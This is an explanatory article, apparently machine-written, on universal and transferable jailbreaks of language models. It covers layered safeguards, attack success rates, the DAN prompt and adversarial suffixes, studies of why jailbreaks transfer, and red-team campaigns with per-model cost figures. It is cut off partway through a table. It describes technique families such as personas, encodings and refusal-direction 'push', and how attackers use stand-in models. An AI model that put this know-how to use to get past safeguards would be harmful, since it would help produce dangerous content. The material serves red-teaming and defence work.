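# Universal and transferable jailbreaks in red-teaming: how developers of language models test for them, take reports of them and patch them

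## What a jailbreak is, and what makes one universal or transferable

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a large language model that gets past its safeguards, so that the model produces an answer its developer has tried to prevent. Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a chemical weapon or with breaking into a computer network, and add further controls around the most capable models. Some writers say "bypass" instead of "jailbreak", and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, treats the two words as synonyms in its post *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

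Many jailbreaks work for only one question on one model. A few work for almost any question, and a few work on models from several companies. Red teams are people or automated systems that attack a model to find weaknesses, either with its developer's permission or in the public interest. They look hardest for these broad jailbreaks because a single one can reveal a weakness in a whole class of safeguards.

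### The layers between a request and an answer

A hosted model runs on its developer's servers, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface. A harmful request to such a model may have to get past several safeguards before the user receives an answer.

Account controls come first and determine who can use which model, and within what limits. In June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 has strong safeguards and is for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and is for a small group of trusted partners working on defensive cybersecurity. OpenAI also varies the limits within one model. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra refuses a broader range of risky cybersecurity requests from accounts that the company assesses as higher risk.

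The request may then pass through a safeguard classifier, a separate automated system, usually smaller than the main model, that blocks requests it classifies as harmful. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8.

If the request gets through, the model itself may still refuse, as its safety training has taught it to do. Other classifiers can check the answer or the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally as it works. OpenAI added activation classifiers against cyber abuse with GPT-5.6, the generation before Astra.

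In monitoring, staff and automated tools search past use for patterns of abuse. This comes too late to stop the first harmful answer, but it can end an attacker's access and show the developer a technique it had missed. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it can study and mitigate jailbreaks. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* concedes that this policy has real drawbacks with customers.

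Not every model has all of these defences. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, that providers of hosted models can add layers of defence beyond safety training and usually do. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, the attacker can directly manipulate how the model runs.

So it matters which layer a given jailbreak defeats. For a harmful answer to reach the user of a hosted model with classifiers at both ends, three things have to happen, and their probabilities multiply:

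$$P(\text{harmful answer}) = P(\text{request passes}) \times P(\text{model complies} \mid \text{request passes}) \times P(\text{answer passes} \mid \text{model complies})$$

In an invented example, someone tries a jailbreak technique on 100 harmful requests. The input classifier lets 60 through, the model complies with 30 of those, and the output classifier catches 27 of the 30 answers, so three harmful answers reach the user. The technique would succeed about half the time in a test of only the model's willingness to comply, but 3% of the time in a test of the whole product. Both figures would be correct for what was tested. Monitoring is not in the formula because it acts later.

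Published jailbreak figures often cover only one layer of a product's defences. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and presents this as an improvement in the model's own refusals. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model, states that OpenAI's jailbreak tests attack the main model without its production safeguards, and that classifiers make the deployed product much harder to jailbreak. A low refusal rate in such a test indicates a real weakness in safety training, but it is a poor estimate of what an ordinary user could extract from the product.

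The same distinction lay behind a public argument in June 2026. Shortly after the release of Fable 5, Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous user known for jailbreaking AI models, posted screenshots and claimed to have got around its restrictions. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported the company's reply that the posts showed someone coaxing the model past its conversational refusals, a long-standing weakness of nearly all language models. The company said the protections against the most serious risks are in classifiers that run separately and stay on. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that reading, but a tester can check it by seeing whether the harmful text came out of the complete product with its classifiers running. A few years earlier, getting past safety training was often enough, but on a heavily guarded model a jailbreak now has to get past the classifiers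 too.

### Breadth over requests and breadth over models

A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on a wide range of harmful requests to the same model. A narrow jailbreak, by contrast, unblocks only one or a few specific behaviours. A transferable jailbreak is found on one model and also works on others. A jailbreak can be universal without being transferable, or the reverse, but people often confuse the two properties, partly because the best-known early research paper had both words in its title. They also call for different repairs. If a universal jailbreak works on only one company's model, only that company has to fix it. A transferable jailbreak, even one that unblocks very little, means that several developers share a weakness and that somebody has to tell all of them.

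Testers measure both kinds of breadth with the attack success rate, or ASR, which is the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer when the jailbreak is in use. For a jailbreak $j$, a model $M$ and a set $R$ of test requests,

$$\mathrm{ASR}(j, M, R) = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} s(j, M, r)$$

where $|R|$ is the number of requests and $s$ equals 1 if the judge (the person or model that decides) counts the answer to request $r$ as a successful jailbreak, and 0 if not. To measure universality, a tester holds $M$ fixed and makes $R$ broad. To measure transfer, the tester keeps $j$ and $R$ and changes $M$.

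An ASR therefore describes a combination of attack, model, test set and judge, and changing any of the four can shift it substantially. OpenAI, for example, built one test set from attacks that automated attackers had developed to beat its earlier models. Those models scored worse on it, and the company warns that the scores do not represent performance on real traffic.

An invented example shows the difference between a universal jailbreak and a transferable one. A red team finds three jailbreaks on Model X and then tries them, unchanged, on Models Y and Z from other developers. The team tests each jailbreak with ten harmful requests, five about cyberattacks and five about biological weapons, all of which the three models refuse when asked directly. The table cells give the number of harmful answers.

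| Jailbreak | Model X | Model Y | Model Z | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 10 (5 cyber, 4 biological) | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 (cyber) | Universal on X; does not transfer |
| B | 1 of 10 (cyber) | 1 of 10 (same request) | 1 of 10 (same request) | Narrow; transfers |
| C | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 (4 cyber, 4 biological) | 9 of 10 (5 cyber, 4 biological) | Universal and transferable |

Averaging across models hides most of these differences. Jailbreak A works on most requests on one model and almost none on the other two, but its ASR over all 30 trials is 33%. Jailbreak B has an ASR of only 10% on each model, yet it gets the same forbidden answer out of three companies' products. A fairer measure of transfer is the share of requests unblocked on the first model that the jailbreak also unblocks on the next. For B that share is one out of one on both Y and Z, while for A it is none of nine on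 Y and at most one of nine on Z.

### How broad is "universal"?

"A wide range of harmful requests" leaves open how wide, and each organisation has filled the gap in its own way.

In their tests of July 2026, Timm and colleagues count a jailbreak as universal if its attack success rate (ASR) exceeds 75% in at least one of five misuse domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Their test set has 72 requests per domain, so a universal jailbreak must get about 55 harmful answers in a single domain. It doesn't have to work in several domains, and most of the universal jailbreaks they found by random search passed the threshold in only one.

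Anthropic sorts jailbreaks into three grades. A minor jailbreak unblocks only requests that are probably harmless and that the classifiers stop as a precaution. A narrow harmful one unblocks a specific harmful behaviour, and a universal one unblocks "an entire class of harmful behaviors". Less than three weeks earlier, in a statement of 12 June, the company had described a universal jailbreak as a method that very broadly bypasses the safeguards and opens up a wide range of cyber capabilities. Anthropic does not specify in either description what share of a class a jailbreak must unblock to count as universal. In a later draft of a severity scale, it measured universality by the number of distinct offensive tasks on which one technique works, and gave a score of zero to a technique that works on a single software vulnerability.

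*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), defines a jailbreak as universal if the same additional text draws out prohibited answers to many different requests, possibly in unrelated domains. A nonuniversal jailbreak works for only one or a few prompts. Many jailbreaks fall between these definitions, and the three-step scale that CNAS proposes for government assessors handles them better: a single prompt, many prompts in one domain, and many prompts across several domains.

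OpenAI's bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws under set terms, require a jailbreak to get answers to every question on a short list, though the exact standard has changed even within this one company. For GPT-5, OpenAI asked for one prompt that would get answers to all ten of its biological and chemical safety questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) asked for one prompt that would do the same for five biological questions, starting from a clean chat and without setting off moderation, so a jailbreak also had to evade the classifiers to count. The ongoing programme that OpenAI (2026) announced in July again defines success by a fixed set of biosafety questions.

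Because of these differences, a jailbreak can be universal under one definition and not under another. Jailbreak A in the table got four of the five biological answers out of Model X, and that 80% is enough for FAR.AI's threshold. Its five out of five in cyber would have met that threshold alone. It also meets the CNAS description and very likely Anthropic's. Under an all-or-nothing rule like OpenAI's, applied to the five biological requests, it fails by one answer. A jailbreak that got all five cyber answers and no biological ones would have an ASR of only 50% over the ten requests, but FAR.AI would call it universal, and Anthropic probably would too. It would be on the middle step of the CNAS scale, and it would not count in a biological bounty.

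Definitions of "universal" also differ on what has to stay the same from one request to the next. CNAS requires the same added text and OpenAI the same prompt, but Anthropic at one point refers to a "method", which could let an attacker reword the prompt for each request. A count of universal jailbreaks, or a claim that nobody has found one, therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition it uses.

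### Early history

The first famous jailbreak was "Do Anything Now", or DAN, which Reddit users created in December 2022, in ChatGPT's first weeks, according to Neowin, citing CNBC. The prompt instructed ChatGPT to play another chatbot that lacked the usual restrictions. CNAS classes it as universal because users could attach it to almost any question. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared online between December 2022 and December 2023, and tested such prompts on six models of the time. Five of the prompts reached an ASR of 0.95 on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days. Dolly had a mean ASR of 0.857 even without a jailbreak, which is a reason to test every model without the attack as well as with it. The best of the three external filters they tested lowered the ASR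 by only 0.091. By the November 2023 version of ChatGPT, OpenAI had reduced the ASR of about 71% of the prompts to below 0.1, although light rewording made the most effective ones work again.

People wrote the DAN prompts by hand. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, produced theirs by automated search on small open models, and tested universality and transfer in separate experiments. To test universality, they developed one string of text for each of two open models, Vicuna and Meta's Llama 2, using 25 harmful requests. They then tried each string on 100 new requests to the same model. Vicuna's string succeeded on 98% of them and Llama 2's on 84%. To test transfer, they developed strings on Vicuna and a second open family, Guanaco, and tried them with 388 new requests on commercial models that had not been used in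 the search. One string succeeded on 47.4% of requests to GPT-3.5, 29.1% to GPT-4 and 36.1% to Google's PaLM 2. The PaLM 2 figure was scored more leniently, since Zou and colleagues checked eight answers per request and needed only one to be harmful. The higher figures that the paper is known for count a request as broken if any of several strings worked. By that measure, success rates already varied widely between models, with 86.6% on GPT-3.5 and 2.1% on Claude 2. All these models date from 2023, so the rates are little evidence of how products of 2026 would perform.

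## How far a jailbreak found on one model works on others

Jailbreaks transfer between current models as unevenly as they did in 2023. In September 2026 Rich Barton-Cooper, an independent researcher, published a test of one fixed jailbreak on 23 models from seven developers: Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models), SpaceXAI (Grok) and Z.ai (GLM). The test included no OpenAI models.

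Barton-Cooper's jailbreak is a template with a slot for any harmful request, and it combines only techniques that were already public. He came across it in September 2025 while working on an unrelated safety project. He had it working reliably on one model within about three hours, and within about three days he had found that it worked unchanged on three of the four leading models of the time. He reported it privately to developers before publishing, and he has not released the template.

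### One template on 23 models

The test set, ClearHarm, has 179 requests about cyberattacks, explosives and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) weapons. Barton-Cooper sent each request to the models both plainly and inside the template. Where a model allowed it, he ran the test once with reasoning off or at its minimum and once with it set to high. Reasoning is the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how specifically and convincingly it complied, and only a score of 1 counted as a success.

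| Model | Developer | Success rate, reasoning off or minimal | Success rate, reasoning high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 100% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 99.4% | 97.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 95.5% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 56.4% | 21.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 34.1% | 25.1% |
| Grok 4 Fast | SpaceXAI | 17.3% | 30.2% |
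| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | 99.4% | 23.5% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 20.1% | 0% |

With the same template, DeepSeek V4 Pro answered almost all of the requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro about a third and Claude Opus 4.6 none. The jailbreak made Opus 4.6 less forthcoming, since it had answered 15 of the requests without the template, mostly on the grounds that the information was public. These results come from a single run of 179 requests, so a gap of a few percentage points between two models means little.

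An overall rate can also hide a high success rate in one subject. Without reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 26 of the 29 cyber requests but only 35 of the other 150. By FAR.AI's threshold of 75% in a single domain, the template would count as universal on that model, even though it failed on two thirds of all the requests.

Newer models mostly resisted the jailbreak better than their predecessors. Its success rate fell from 100% on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 0% on the company's three later models in the test, and from 99.4% on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to near zero on Muse Spark 1.1, with a single doubtful success. DeepSeek's newest model resisted it no better than its older ones. Barton-Cooper did not rework the 2025 template for the newer models, so the decline shows that this jailbreak has become less effective, but is weaker evidence of how well those models would resist a new one.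 At least one model's safeguards seem to have changed after release. Grok 4 was among the models he could jailbreak most reliably in autumn 2025, but in the later test the jailbreak worked on only 11.2% of requests.

Reasoning made some models more resistant to the jailbreak and others more vulnerable. Kimi K3 identified the prompt as a jailbreak attempt in at least 86% of its reasoning texts, and it gave no harmful answers with reasoning on. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, turning reasoning on raised the success rate from 91.6% to 98.9%. In the reasoning summaries that Google provides for the Gemini 2.5 models, Barton-Cooper found signs that the models had accepted the template at once and used the extra text to make the harmful answer more detailed.

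The filters around the models also gave mixed results. He used empty responses as a rough sign that a filter had intervened. Muse Spark 1.1 returned nothing for 114 of the 179 templated requests without reasoning and for all 179 with reasoning. The Grok models returned nothing for 30% to 41% of the plain requests but answered or refused every templated one, so the refusals of templated requests had to come from the model itself.

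Barton-Cooper also removed the template's six parts one at a time and ran the test again on some of the older models, without reasoning. The models depended on different parts. Removing the most important part cut the success rate by 98 percentage points on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but by only 49, to 47%, on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every part except one made a difference on at least one model. Removing a part also shortens the prompt, and he could not fully separate the effect of length from the effect of the missing part.

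### How many of the successes were real

Because a model had judged the answers, Barton-Cooper had a coding agent check those with full marks for any that opened with a refusal. By his published counts, 30 of 3,068 did, or about 1%. Of those 30, 13 went on to give a long answer with operational content.

An error of 1% matters a good deal when jailbreaks almost never work on a model, though it hardly matters for one that complied with 178 of 179 requests. The only success on Muse Spark was a refusal with little after it, and none of the five successes on Gemini 3.5 Flash with reasoning was clean. On Gemini 3 Pro with reasoning, 11 of the 39 successes were doubtful. The audit also made a mistake. It passed the one success on Grok 4.5 as clean, although that answer began with a refusal and later broke off midway.

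The agent looked only at answers that had received full marks, so it could not find jailbreaks that the judge had underrated. It also did not check whether the instructions would work. To assess this, an expert at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio read some of the biological answers from Gemini and Grok. The expert found them incomplete or scientifically wrong in places, but full of actionable detail on high-risk topics.

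### Replications of the 2023 results

The belief that jailbreaks transfer widely owes much to the attack suffixes of Zou and colleagues, strings of mostly meaningless text that go at the end of a request. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the automated search on the same combinations of source models, three times for each combination, and tried the results on 13 open models. They replaced the original judge, which looked for certain phrases in the answer, with a safety classifier. They also subtracted whatever the model would have answered anyway:

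$$\Delta\mathrm{ASR} = \max(0,\ \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{with suffix}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{without suffix}})$$

The mean gain was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B and Starling-7B-β, even though the test used the same requests as the search that developed the suffixes. Developers had trained all three models for safety using preference optimisation, which steers a model towards answers that human or automated raters prefer. Suffixes carried over to some models without such training, including MPT-7B and Guanaco-7B, but not to all.

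Running the search directly on the preference-trained models did not help. Suffixes found on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 failed on the 13-billion version, and vice versa. Even the suffixes found on the 13-billion version raised the success rate on that model by only 4 points on average.

Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little to GPT-4, and they say their results do not contradict the original measurements. They claim that the search seldom finds a good suffix, and that a good suffix seldom works on most other models. The two papers also calculate success rates differently. The best-known rates from 2023 counted a success if any of several suffixes worked, which is the figure that matters to an attacker who can try many. The replication averaged over three suffixes, which is the figure a tester needs to judge whether a particular suffix threatens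 other companies' models.

Transfer rates also go out of date quickly. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that the success rate of publicly released suffixes on GPT models had fallen to about 5% by June 2024, probably because of patches. *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) found success rates of 15.5% on GPT-3.5 and 17% on GPT-4, and calls this substantial transfer because the same kind of attack had reached only 9% on Llama 2. The comparison is fair evidence of shared weaknesses, but about five in six attempts on GPT-4 still failed.

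Jailbreaks transfer less well from open models to recent closed models than between open models. *JailBound* (2026) developed attacks on the open model Qwen2.5-14B and tried them, unchanged, on Claude Sonnet 4.5, where 20.8% succeeded on average. The attacks succeeded much more often on several open models from other families. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, studied the related problem of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. The attacks they developed on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5, but a search that could query GPT-5 directly succeeded about 5% of the time.

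Image jailbreaks transfer even less well. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) covered more than 40 models that accept both images and text, and reported that broadly transferable image jailbreaks were very hard to find. It found some partial transfer between models that had started from identical parameters.

None of this conflicts with Barton-Cooper's results. An automated search fits a suffix or an image closely to the model it runs on, while a person wrote Barton-Cooper's template in readable language that any capable model can follow. This probably explains much of the difference in transfer, though none of these studies compared the two kinds of jailbreak under the same conditions.

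### Why jailbreaks transfer

Two models may share a weakness because they were trained on similar data by similar methods, because they represent text internally in similar ways, or because one was trained on the other's answers. Researchers have tested all three explanations, but only on open models without external classifiers, so the results apply only to safety training.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested the idea of similar representations on 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They gave every model 10,329 jailbreak prompts (33 techniques applied to 313 harmful requests) and collected ten answers to each. They then measured how alike two models are without using any harmful text. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they listed the 100 other prompts that a model represents most similarly,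 and compared the lists between models. If $G_A$ is the set of all such neighbour pairs for model $A$, and $G_B$ the same for model $B$, the similarity is

$$m(A,B) = \frac{|G_A \cap G_B|}{|G_A \cup G_B|}$$

Two models that agree on 50 of every 100 neighbours have a similarity of 50/150, or 0.33.

No pair of models that represented text very similarly showed weak transfer. In these pairs, the jailbreaks that were strong on one model were the ones that worked on the other. Some dissimilar pairs also showed strong transfer, so similarity cannot be the only cause. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters. This is a correlation, and models that represent text alike often also share a developer and training data.

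To look for a causal link, Angell and colleagues deliberately made models more alike. They trained a "student" model on answers that a "teacher" model from another family gave to 52,000 harmless instructions, and mixed in the student's own refusals so that it would keep refusing harmful requests. The training data included none of the teacher's answers to harmful requests. With Gemma-2 27B as teacher and Qwen-2.5 14B as student, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours in every 100 to about 59. Jailbreaks that were strong on the student then worked better on the teacher, and the same happened with two other pairs of models.

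This is the best evidence that training on another model's outputs, even harmless ones, leads to shared weaknesses. It does not prove that similar representations fully explain the transfer, because gains in transfer did not closely track gains in similarity.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for the part of the representation that matters. Earlier work had found that many models have a "refusal direction", the difference between a model's average activations on harmful prompts and its average activations on harmless ones:

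$$v = \bar{a}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{a}_{\text{harmless}}$$

The further a prompt's activations lie along $v$, the more the model treats the prompt as harmful. With $a_p$ for the activations on prompt $p$ alone and $a_{p+s}$ for those with suffix $s$ added, the "push" of the suffix is

$$\Delta = \langle a_p, v\rangle - \langle a_{p+s}, v\rangle$$

A large push means that the suffix has made a harmful request look more like a harmless one.

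Ball and colleagues generated 10,000 suffixes on each of four small models and tested which features predicted whether a suffix would work on requests other than the one it was generated for. Push was the strongest predictor on three of the four models. Similarity in meaning between the requests mattered very little.

Most of that analysis concerns transfer between requests on a single model. For transfer between models, it covers only Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. Suffixes from Llama 3.2, the harder of the two to jailbreak, worked on Qwen 2.5 far more often than the reverse, and push again predicted which ones would succeed. Suffixes from Qwen 2.5 had too few successes on Llama 3.2 to analyse.

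Researchers found it hard to isolate the role of training data until they could train many models that differed in only one respect. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used models of one billion parameters pretrained on 25 data mixtures, with three pretraining runs per mixture. These runs differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. The researchers gave two copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy, which made 150 models. They measured how often each model failed to refuse each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, and correlated the results between pairs of models.

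| What the two models share | Mean correlation across jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|
| Pretraining run, data mixture and safety training | 0.984 |
| Data mixture and safety training | 0.811 |
| Safety training only | 0.779 |

Similar data does not appear to be the main reason that two models break on the same jailbreaks, since most of the drop in correlation came from rerunning the pretraining on the same data. Data mattered more for how often a model breaks, accounting for 49% of the variation between models. Switching to other public safety data barely changed the gap between the first two rows.

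A correlation of 0.779 is still high, and the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model worked about 92% as often on a model with different pretraining data. So Chang and colleagues do not show that transfer is rare. All their models share an architecture and a method of safety training, which may explain much of the remaining transfer. They also counted any response that wasn't a refusal as a success, so some successes may have contained nothing harmful.

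Another explanation is that transfer depends on where an attack acts. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) compared two kinds of attack on image classifiers. Changes to the raw image, which every classifier receives in the same form, often transferred, while changes to a classifier's internal representations showed little or no transfer. This could explain why image jailbreaks transfer poorly, because each vision-language model has its own way of passing a picture to its language model. The experiment on classifiers does not prove that this is the reason.

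### Stand-in models and separate fixes

A red team without access to a closed model's internals can search for jailbreaks on an open model and then try them on the closed one. A success gives the team a finding to confirm on the real product, but a failure is hard to interpret because an outsider usually cannot tell what caused it. *JailBound* lists filters, model size and differences in safety training among the possible reasons for its lower success rate on Claude. A closed model that resists many jailbreaks found on other models may still be vulnerable to one developed on it directly, as GPT-5 was for Hofer and colleagues.

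Transfer also depends on which model is used as the stand-in. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, the jailbreak template that worked best on one model, out of 91, was also the best on a model pretrained afresh on the same data in only 27% of pairs. It was the best on both models in 67% of pairs when they shared a pretraining run and differed only in the order of their safety training. Developers can test on close relatives of their own products, which outsiders can rarely do. The uneven transfer between Llama 3.2 and Qwen suggests searching on a model that is hard to jailbreak, but such a model yields few jailbreaks to try. In tests for *AnchorRep* (2026), a proposed defence against transfer, suffixes developed directly on Llama-3-8B worked 5% of the time, compared with 77% for those developed on a Mistral model.

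Partial transfer can help defenders. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) tests a safeguard that first sends each prompt to a very small model, has it write 20 draft answers, and blocks the prompt if a safety classifier flags more than 15% of them. A jailbreak does not have to work on the small model every time to be caught, because harmless prompts almost never produce an unsafe draft. Compared with a classifier that saw only the prompt, the safeguard reduced the share of jailbreaks that got through by 32.4% on average, while still letting 98% of harmless prompts pass. The reduction was 57% for one type of automated attack but only about 8% for another.

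When a jailbreak transfers, each affected developer has to fix its own models. Barton-Cooper's template failed on Anthropic's newer models but still worked on DeepSeek's. He reports that some developers have fixed the problem while others have kept releasing new models without addressing it. Copying another company's fix may not be enough, because the template's success depended on different parts of it for different models. A filter that recognised only the part that mattered most for Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have missed a version without that part, and Gemini 2.5 Pro still answered nearly half of the requests made with that version.

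## How red teams search for universal jailbreaks, and what "none found" means

Because jailbreaks transfer unevenly between models, a red team has to test a particular model to find out whether it has a universal jailbreak. If the team finds none, the safeguards may be strong, or the search may just have been weak. In 2026 one team found no universal jailbreaks in two models that another team had broken within hours.

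### From single prompts to reusable techniques

Testing a model with whole prompts copied from the internet, as Shen and colleagues did, stops being useful once developers block those exact prompts. Timm and colleagues, who ran FAR.AI's tests in 2026, therefore write their own general version of each technique they take from published jailbreaks and combine the techniques into new jailbreaks.

Their collection has 67 techniques: 23 ways of presenting the harmful request, 21 additions such as a persona for the model, 17 changes of form (such as encoding the text or turning it into an image) and 6 fixed follow-up messages. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, even if each jailbreak uses at most one change of form. Techniques often work better together than alone, so a model that resists all 67 one at a time may still fail against some combinations.

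Attackers also need techniques they can reuse. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) argues that a serious cyberattack takes a model dozens to hundreds of turns. Finding a new jailbreak for every turn would take rapidly increasing effort and make the model's work worse. OpenAI therefore focuses more on universal jailbreaks than on those that unlock a single task. Its testers first try a candidate on a handful of questions. If it works on several, they test it on long hacking exercises, where it has to keep working throughout.

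### The steps of a campaign

A red team first chooses a misuse domain. Timm and colleagues chose their five domains partly because these include cyberattacks and biological weapons, where developers have put the most work into safeguards. They reason that a developer whose safeguards fail there probably has weak safeguards elsewhere.

Before anyone starts searching, the team then chooses the requests and decides what counts as success. FAR.AI's set has 360 requests. Half are technical questions, each reviewed by two outside experts, and half are plainer questions with an obviously harmful purpose. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used only eight questions, all about CBRN weapons, to test Anthropic's safeguard classifiers. The bar was high, since answers had to contain at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Whichever set a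 team uses, it should hold some requests back for later, because a jailbreak tuned on eight requests may work only on those eight.

Red teams also differ in their access and budget. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave its outside testers a special interface that behaved like the product but also showed them each classifier's verdict as it came in and the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations. A real attacker with an ordinary account sees only whether an answer arrives. The extra information helps testers find weak points faster, so their results overstate how quickly such an attacker would succeed. In Anthropic's programme, the budget was a bounty that rose with the number of questions a jailbreak answered, up to a top reward of $25,000 to $35,000 depending on the round.

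Red teams can search by hand, by machine or both. A person draws on experience of what tends to work. A machine can try thousands of combinations that nobody would think of, or repeatedly change one jailbreak in response to the target's answers. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, announced what it describes as an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

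The team also records how much effort it spends searching, because "none found" is meaningless without that record. Cunningham and colleagues asked participants how long each jailbreak had taken and estimated total working time from usage logs. They left out people who rarely triggered a refusal, because those people may have joined only to use the model for free.

Finally, the team gives its findings to the developer. FAR.AI sent the affected companies full transcripts that it did not publish. The UK institute and OpenAI worked in rounds. The institute reported jailbreaks, OpenAI changed the safeguards, and the institute attacked again.

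### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In late June and July 2026, Timm and colleagues ran the same 1,500 jailbreaks against the leading models of four companies. A program built 1,000 of them at random from the 67 techniques. One experienced red-teamer designed the other 500 from the same techniques, without tailoring them to any model or domain.

Testing every jailbreak on all 360 requests would have taken 540,000 trials per model, so the team screened them in three stages. It first tried each jailbreak on eight requests per domain and kept it in the domains where it worked on at least four. The jailbreak then had to work on half of 24 new requests. If it passed, the team tried it on the domain's full set of requests, where it had to reach the 75% threshold. The first stage discards few good candidates because, by the binomial formula, a jailbreak that works on exactly 75% of requests has about a 97%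 chance of passing it.

| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Cost to find one, chemical | $102 | $307 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Cost to find one, biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
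| Cost to find one, radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Cost to find one, explosives | $164 | $316 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Cost to find one, cyber | $206 | $581 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

More than three quarters of the expert's combinations were universal on Grok 4.5, compared with about 6% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 2%. The expert's jailbreaks were also more likely to work in three or more domains. But both searches tended to succeed most on the same pairings of model and domain, and their success rates across the ten pairings had a rank correlation of 0.93. The expert was better at exploiting known weaknesses but did not find a different kind, perhaps unsurprisingly, since both searches used the same 67 techniques.

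The counts also include many near-duplicates. Two jailbreaks that differ only in persona or encoding are counted separately, so 385 universal jailbreaks represent fewer than 385 separate flaws to fix.

The cost figures are estimates for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools and works through the random combinations. This attacker tests each one on eight requests, drops it if it fails on more than half, and runs about 100 trials on the rest to confirm that they are reliable. In simplified form,

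$$\text{cost} \approx \text{price per trial} \times \text{trials per combination} \times \text{combinations tried before one works}$$

and the full version adds a correction for near-duplicates. An attacker who skipped the quick test would pay $719 instead of $102 for a chemical jailbreak on Grok 4.5. The ranking of the models stayed the same under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried, so the costs are more useful for comparing models than as prices.

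The number of universal jailbreaks found in a single model varied a lot by domain. Neither search found a universal biological jailbreak on Grok 4.5, although the expert had found ten on Grok 4.3. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

Some of the counts are probably too low because the automated judge was strict. When people labelled 600 of the answers, they found that it had missed 23.6% of the real successes. If it missed that share for every jailbreak, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. In biology, where the judge missed a third, even a perfect jailbreak would score only 67%. The misses can't have been spread that evenly, since ten biological jailbreaks passed on Grok 4.3, but some jailbreaks that deserved to pass probably failed. The judge's strictness probably doesn't explain the zeros for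 Anthropic and OpenAI. People also read 200 randomly chosen answers from earlier models from those companies, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. They initially counted five GPT-5.5 answers as successes that the judge had missed, but reversed all five on a blind second reading.

The more important limit is that all 1,500 jailbreaks were static, meaning they were fixed before the test began and did not change in response to what the model did. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adapt to the target because these cost too much to run on so many models and requests, though they acknowledge that such methods can work especially well on the most robust models. They present their test as a minimum standard, which identifies models that are easy to jailbreak but does not establish that the others are secure.

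### Four searches on GPT-5.6 Sol

At least four groups looked for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol within about two months, and their results show how much the outcome depends on who is searching.

| Who searched | Access | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
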